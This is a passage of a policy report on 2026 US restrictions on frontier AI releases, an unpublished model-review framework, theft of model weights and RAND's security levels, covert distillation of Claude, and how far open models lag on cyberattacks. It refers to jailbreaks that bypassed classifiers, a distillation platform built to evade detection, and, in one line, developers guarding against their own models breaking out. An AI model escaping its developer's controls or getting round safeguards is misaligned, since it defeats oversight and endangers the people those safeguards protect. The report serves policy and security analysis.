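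No law or regulation required OpenAI to comply, and the executive order's framework did not yet exist. OpenAI said cooperating was the "strongest path to broader availability". It objected to the process becoming a long-term default because the process kept the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the staggered launch "bad news", as Berker (2026) reported in *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*.

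Also on 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, even though it has the stronger safeguards. The government evidently trusted approved users more than safeguards meant to restrain everyone.

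### The terms on which wide access returned

| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of restriction | Export-control letter | Export-control letter | Informal request |
| Restricted from | 12 June | 12 June | 26 June, at launch |
| Limited access | From 26 June, about 100 organisations | None | From 26 June, about 20 companies |
| Restriction ended | Controls lifted 30 June, but access still only for vetted users | Controls lifted 30 June, public access from 1 July | Public access from 9 July |

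Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

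Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside computing power for government research. It published these promises the same day but did not describe them as conditions for lifting the order. International members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 then, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government over their access.

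OpenAI regained wide access through further CAISI testing and meetings with officials. It sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. A source then told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", but a White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

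The official's statement accurately describes the law that applied to OpenAI, but not what happened to Anthropic, which faced criminal penalties if it let foreigners use two models it had already released.

### The July reports and the vulnerability clearinghouse

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government was now choosing which organisations could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report as saying that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme required government approval. A Greek account of the report, reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, is more cautious and says that a new mechanism could give the White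 House that role.

David Sacks, who had opposed the executive order before Trump signed it, called the development worrying and warned that bureaucracy could cost the United States its lead in AI. Companies that wanted early access did not know how to get it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

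Constantin linked the selection of recipients to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched on 14 July. The clearinghouse comes from a different section of the executive order than the selection does, and it does not change the process for reviewing models, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It is a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, with voluntary help from companies.

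Gold Eagle is meant to keep organisations from using AI to search for a flaw that others are already looking for, or from repairing the same flaw twice. Gold (2026) wrote in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that industry and government engineers confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and work on fixes. The White House did not name the participants. It should reduce duplicated work, but the volunteer maintainers who fell behind during Project Glasswing will still need people and money to write the patches.

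### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for reviewing models by the order's deadline of 1 August and invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand. It added that companies not at the briefing would struggle to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source AI were largely left out of the preview, and argued that the large companies that had read the rules had an advantage.

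In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that also wrote to the White House, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. Altman nonetheless disclosed that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and had found the process "productive".

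The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) examined what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. There is no sign in public reporting that it had done so by early December. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a separate voluntary safety accord, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) covered only progress with the accord.

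Keeping tests of cyber capabilities secret is easy to justify, because a published test could show attackers what to attempt and let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. These reasons do not explain why the government would also keep the review procedure or the criteria for trusted partners confidential.

### How a voluntary review can work as a licence

Unlike a licence, the executive order does not require a company to get permission before acting or punish it for acting without permission. But lawyers warned in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026) that the framework might become "de facto mandatory", because a developer that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

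The June order against Anthropic showed that the Commerce Department could remove a model from the market in one evening, whether or not a court would later uphold the decision. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted an informal request that it openly disliked. It could have refused and gone to court, but even a successful lawsuit might have taken longer than the delay, which was 13 days between its limited launch and wide release.

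An informal process can be quicker than a statutory one, and the government can adjust it for each model. But it leaves companies unsure what will satisfy officials. Nobody outside the government knows which models are covered, because the threshold is classified and the order does not define it. The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework may miss dangerous models if the criteria are too narrow or a major developer declines to take part.

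Under the order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, but responsibility was much less clear in practice. The Commerce Department sent the letter to Anthropic, two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, and CAISI ran the tests. Lutnick wanted approval from every relevant part of the government, which suggests that any one of them might have been able to delay a release.

Companies have no obvious way to appeal. The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Legion LegalTech could challenge a formal directive, but a developer that agrees to a request has no order to contest. A security company that the government leaves off the partner list may not learn why.

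Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and under the 12 June letter Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute's foreign staff continue testing. In September Altman spoke of working closely with safety institutes in the United States and Britain, so some foreign testing may still be possible. Allies that depend on American models to defend their networks have not seen the framework's terms, so they cannot plan around them.

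### The case for a statutory process

Anthropic wants the government to have the legal power to block unsafe releases, including Anthropic's. It objected to the June directive because the government had not acted under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After regaining access, it asked for rules written into regulation and applied equally to every frontier developer. The experts who opposed the directive disagreed about whether to regulate AI at all, but according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they agreed that any controls should rest on scientific evaluation and democratic rule-making.

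A statute could define which models are covered, set a deadline for the government's answer, and require officials to give reasons that a court could examine, while keeping the tests classified. Congress had at least two relevant proposals when the Congressional Research Service reviewed its options in July. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set out security testing for frontier models and frameworks for transparency and assessment.

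The government could also make its existing controls clearer without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could publish a temporary export-control category describing the technical features of the models that concern the bureau. Developers would then know in advance when they needed a licence, but the bureau would still have to show that using a hosted model counts as an export.

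Any legal test also needs a way to judge how serious a failed safeguard is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it allows
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone can find the technique

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first because weaker models could do the same things. A scale like this would have given officials in June something firmer to argue about than whether a bypass existed. But the companies would be writing the standard the government used to judge their products, so a law that adopted it would need independent testers to assign the scores.

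The main objection to compulsory review is delay. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomed the voluntary order as a "phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). A 30-day review would take up a twelfth to a sixth of the 6-to-12-month lead that Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to have. The delay could be shorter if the review ran alongside the developer's own testing, as OpenAI's early previews did for GPT-5.6. It could be longer if the government had too few testers to meet the deadline. The executive order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would pay for some of the new work.

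## Copying a restricted model by theft or distillation

The limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government placed on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 depended on the developers keeping control of the weights. Anyone who steals the weights escapes such limits completely. A competitor can also escape them in part, without breaking into anything, by training its own model on a hosted model's answers.

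### What a thief gains from one copy

When the Commerce Department's letter arrived on 12 June 2026, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every user, but a stolen copy would have kept running. Identity checks, classifiers and account bans would not have applied to it. The thief could also have made more copies, so recovering the first would have achieved little.

According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to use it: its architecture, which is the plan of how its units connect, and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers know it, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. However, a stolen copy does not improve, so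 a thief who wants next year's model has to steal that too or train a successor.

RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of theft, so it evidently did not count these leaks.

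### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should usually stop. Each level includes the protections of those below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the protections it adds |
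|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
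| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage with no outside connection, except for models in use; eight layers |

Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. A developer may have excellent software security and still lose its model's weights through a forgotten second copy or an employee who takes a bribe. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a developer at security level 2 (SL2), which does not defend against them.

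Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave the computer that holds them makes them slower to steal. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and copying them at one megabyte a second would take 18 days. The same limit would still allow more than 150,000 words of answers a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such a limit would be very useful and would hardly affect customers, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

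In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the highest levels. A few thought SL3 protections would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of the requirements for an AI data centre, but it does not show that any data centre meets them.

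A spy may also want the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to obtain them and notes that some methods can be learned from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Hardware limits on outgoing data would not prevent either. If better algorithms explain as much of recent progress as Kaplan believes, a stolen method could be worth more to a well-equipped rival than stolen weights, because the rival could use it in every later model.

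### How well developers protect their weights

Developers do not publicly state which of RAND's security levels they meet, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also said that some developers still had model weights on researchers' laptops, which would not meet SL2.

In early April 2026, Anthropic made security a company-wide priority because it expected Mythos to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to copy a very large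 file out unnoticed. Anthropic now has to guard against both attackers who use AI to break in and its own models breaking out.

The company then delayed a training run. In October, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several voluntary steps by the company, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, which may be the one in the filing. The delay he described was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment with human values, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.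 Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it.

Anthropic has also built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security problems it discovered in its own systems. The total does not show how many could have helped a thief reach the weights. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, a developer that has searched less thoroughly probably has thousands of similar flaws left to fix.

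Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's security, and publishing every detail would help attackers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers describe their security publicly in general terms and give the details to a government agency on request. Developers would also have to protect their whole development environment, including from their own staff, and test their defences regularly.

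### How distillation works

To distil a hosted model, a developer sends it many tasks that require the skill the developer wants, records the answers, and trains a student model to produce similar ones. The developer holds the student's weights and can publish them.

Distillers can also use the teacher model for reinforcement learning. They have used Claude to write practice tasks for a student model and to grade the student's answers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Developers also use distillation legitimately, often to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

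Distillation takes little compute or money because the teacher's developer has already done the work of finding good answers. A model learning by trial and error may fail at a hard problem many times before it succeeds, while a student can start from a finished solution. Suppose a distiller collects 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens in all. Training a student with 95 billion active parameters on them would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of what it would take to pre-train the same student on 35 trillion tokens. The answers would cost $4 million at the $125 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. However, the student must already be a capable model, so the distiller still needs the chips to pre-train it.

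A student model that only imitates its teacher has no source of answers better than the teacher's, and it learns the teacher's mistakes. It also improves most at the kinds of task the developer chose for distillation. Amodei wrote in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic that distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but could not make them equal or superior. A student that gets only practice tasks from its teacher has more room to improve, because it may find solutions the teacher would have missed. But the developer then does much of the work with its own research and chips.

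A developer that copies by distillation also has to wait for each new model to be released. The Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting Claude's answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its requests to the new model.

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Its May paper on 2028 reports that when CAISI tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test does not show that distillation caused the difference, because developers also decide how much safety training to give their models.

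### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects that would pass Chinese censorship |
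| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the total. Accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so an individual account might not have looked unusual. Anthropic identified the companies partly from internet addresses and from data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its findings but published only a summary of the evidence, and its post includes no response from the three companies.

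OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate models from OpenAI and other leading US companies, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The article does not give the number of accounts or exchanges involved in OpenAI's case.

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He also alleged that the company had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distillation, which switched between ways of reaching Fable to avoid detection.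 Li (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* that the government was investigating both allegations.

Moonshot had not replied publicly by 23 July. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and said that China respects intellectual property. The Chinese government had earlier attributed the country's AI progress to its own research and investment and to international cooperation.

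Some industry experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3, due to the June suspension. That is too short for Fable's answers to have contributed much to pre-training, though they might have improved K3 during post-training. Fable 5's classifiers may also have passed some of Moonshot's requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The earlier Claude models in Anthropic's February account could have contributed more, since Moonshot had much longer to use their answers.

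### How much of the followers' progress distillation explains

There is no good public estimate of how much a developer gains by distilling another developer's model. To measure this, a researcher would have to train the same model with and without the other model's answers, or at least know what data the developer used. Chinese developers that publish their weights usually keep that data private.

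Anthropic wrote in February that the three companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models through distillation. Its May paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese developers use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which those developers' business model depends. But in the same paper, Anthropic credits Chinese developers with world-class talent and says that smuggled and rented chips, as well as distillation, have kept the American lead small.

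In an April 2026 cable, the US State Department said that distilled models appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". If that is right, distillation has helped developers catch up less than their benchmark scores suggest, and comparisons based on those scores understate the American lead.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained. Even 1,000 examples can be enough to improve a capable model, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped it substantially, though MiniMax had 13 million. Anthropic also counted only the activity it detected on its own models, so Chinese developers may have collected more answers without being caught, or from other American companies.

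Anthropic has an interest in making distillation look important, because it competes with these companies and can cite distillation to answer people who see Chinese progress as proof that export controls have failed. Chinese developers and officials have an interest in playing it down. The evidence suggests that distillation helped, particularly with coding and tool use, but does not show whether Chinese developers would be a few weeks or a year further behind without it.

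### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Anthropic has tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The extra checks also affect students, independent researchers and new companies, who may be the least able to produce business records. Anthropic's post does not include the number of legitimate applicants delayed or turned away.

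Its detection systems look for very large numbers of similar requests about a narrow set of skills, and for accounts that act together. Honest work can look much the same, such as when a company asks the same question about each of 50,000 contracts or a researcher tests a model on thousands of similar problems. On Fable 5, a customer wrongly suspected of distillation gets an answer from a weaker model. Detecting patterns across many requests also requires the developer to keep records of what customers ask, which is a drawback for anyone with confidential work.

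A cap on requests per account would have to be very low to stop 24,000 accounts averaging 700 exchanges each, and many ordinary customers would reach it first. Anthropic is also developing ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. That may be difficult for content such as detailed reasoning, which helps a student model learn and helps a person check an answer.

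Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and wants the government to make such sharing easier. This would make it harder for a distiller banned by one company to move to another, but also for an honest customer whom the first company had wrongly flagged. More organisations would also receive data about customers. A right of appeal and a limit on how long companies keep the data would reduce both problems.

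Regional bans affect the most people, and their benefit is the least certain. Anthropic's refusal to serve China shuts out many people who have nothing to do with distillation. Resellers now provide access instead, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. The ban may have contributed to that problem by sending ordinary Chinese customers to the same resellers.

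Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the US government might impose sanctions on Moonshot and add it to the Entity List. By May, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on distillation. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that large-scale covert distillation is illegal. A law that defined the offence too broadly could threaten researchers and small companies that train models on another model's answers with permission. Sanctions could discourage American businesses from using K3, but they could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Semafor's technology editor argued in *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that governments "can’t stop software at the border" and should strengthen their own defences.

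## How long a lead lasts before others catch up

It is hard to tell how much of followers' progress comes from distillation, rented chips, more efficient methods or their own research, but easier to measure how far behind they are. The lag is the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and in a follower's model. It limits how long a restriction on a single model can work, because vetting that model's users achieves much less once anyone can download a comparable one.

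### How to measure a lag

An analyst takes a follower's score on some test and looks for the earliest leading model that scored at least as high. If the follower's model came out on date *D*, and a leading model first reached that score on date *T*, then:

lag = *D* − *T*

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), measures how many months open-weight models took to match the scores of closed ones. It covers 23 models that each set a new open-weight record on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several difficult tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level, although the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3.

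A lag measured this way is the time since the leaders were at the follower's current level, but a government deciding whether to restrict a new model wants to know how long followers will take to reach that model. The two figures match only if leaders and followers keep improving at the same steady rate. After an unusually large jump by a leader, followers have further to go and may take longer to catch up than past lags suggest.

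### Epoch AI's estimates

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a statistical method from school examinations. scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that each AI model has a single level of ability, and each test has a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best predict all the known scores, so the index can compare models that have not taken the same tests.

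Epoch AI estimated that from January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models were on average 3.5 months behind the best closed ones (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The lag varied a great deal, and it disappeared for some weeks in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and by 8 points on the index (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright raises the lag to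 six months.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Four months is within the uncertainty of the first estimate, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two. The newer figure averages the gap over every day, including the months between open releases, when the best open model is getting older. Both figures may be too low, because developers do not always release their strongest closed models. For example, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

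### The lag in cyber capabilities

A model can catch up in general ability and still be much worse at attacking software. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which tested skills such as finding vulnerabilities, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suited a person with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for at least ten years of experience.

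GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's earlier tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

Open models did less well on long attacks. AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and that gap is the upper end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at cyberattacks even then. AISI's estimate therefore describes the best open-weight model, and a typical one may be further behind.

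AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls, the testers also cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long task. Nobody defends the simulated networks, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

Lower prices narrow the gap for an attacker who can afford many attempts. At advertised prices, one full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

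### Why the estimates differ

Studies of the same model can disagree widely about how far it trails the leaders. In April 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance, two of them not public. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek had selected for its own report, the model looked about as capable as models that were two months old.

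| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Tests selected by DeepSeek | about 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | at least 7 |
| Government suite with private tests (CAISI) | about 8 |

The disagreement probably arises mainly because developers can prepare for a public test. They may accidentally train a model on the test's questions, or train it on similar ones until its score rises. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a public mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with GPT-5.5's 78%.

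*How far behind are open models?*, a study by the makers of the private benchmark WeirdML, used about 110 data points from 17 tests. It found that open models lagged closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. If the private tests are right, public tests understate the gap by almost half. The study suggests that the lag in real work may be longer still, because closed developers have more business customers and get more feedback from them, but it did not measure this directly.

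Private tests can also make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to retain data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform slightly worse. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented chips and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. Closed developers may also have access to some of the private questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The estimate of eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too high.

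The studies disagree on whether the lag is growing, though each may be right about what it measured. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. AISI found that it had shrunk in cyber capabilities, and yaroslavvb found the same on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed at first to have ended China's lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the day after the model's launch that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

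K3's estimated lag again depended on the test. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to office-style agent work and short coding problems, where K3 was strong. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, K3 scored 155.5 and lagged by 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

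K3 was also well behind at cyberattacks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models scored far higher than either. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for about half the flaws.

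On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. So from 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced, anyone with enough chips could run a model that sometimes takes over a small, undefended network without human help.

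The private testing company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of its long attack scenarios. Closed models had first done so in early 2026. K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve searching real software for unknown flaws.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights in early November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (both 53) and below only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it ranked first among open-weight models but only 13th overall in Agent Arena, which is based on more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave models long tasks.

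Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with 83.0% for Fable 5.1, 91.0% for Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The gap is partly deliberate, since Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training data to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, this lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%, still ahead of K3.

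### The defender's window

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. But a defender cannot use all of it, because a flaw stays open until somebody has found it, written a repair and installed it. The useful window is:

window = lag − (time to get access + time to find flaws + time to install repairs)

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's figures suggest that followers would need 4 to 7 months to catch up, and Anthropic expected 6 to 12. scaling01 treated Mythos Preview as a larger jump than usual and extended the trend in Chinese models' scores on Epoch AI's index. On that trend, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a plausible range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

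Anthropic did not let all defenders in at once, so the time left after getting access differs greatly between them.

| Defenders, by date of access | If the lag is 4 months | 7 months | 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners (7 April) | 17 weeks | 31 weeks | 48 weeks |
| About 150 more organisations (2 June) | 9 weeks | 23 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Applicants under the October programme (6 October) | none | 5 weeks | 22 weeks |

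Defenders still had to find and repair flaws in these weeks. Open-source maintainers patched 75 serious flaws in the first six weeks. At that pace, patching the 530 that Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May would have taken more than ten months, though many of the reports were recent and the pace may have picked up. Users then had to install each patch, and there are no good figures for how long that took.

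Whether followers have caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the skill. K3 had not caught up in July. But by October Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software, and in Moonshot's results K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. A downloadable model therefore probably came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits in early November, just under seven months after Mythos Preview was announced.

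That conclusion depends on Anthropic's statement and on Moonshot's own test, which may not have used the same settings as the government one. ExploitBench also gives the model a known flaw, whereas much of the concern about Mythos Preview was that it could find unknown ones. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro, so it is unclear whether any downloadable model matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws or carrying out a long attack.

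Defenders were still busy when the weights came out. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October that people had begun to call "Black October". More people were working on patches than before, but attack responders were under strain. A seven-month lag left defenders who had to wait for the October programme about a month to do everything.

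### Who has to wait longest

A restriction delays some people longer than others, which a single figure for the lag doesn't show. Commey built his economic model around this unequal delay, which he calls asymmetric proliferation. He assumes that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each have their own constant chance per year, λ, of obtaining an adequate substitute for a withheld AI model.

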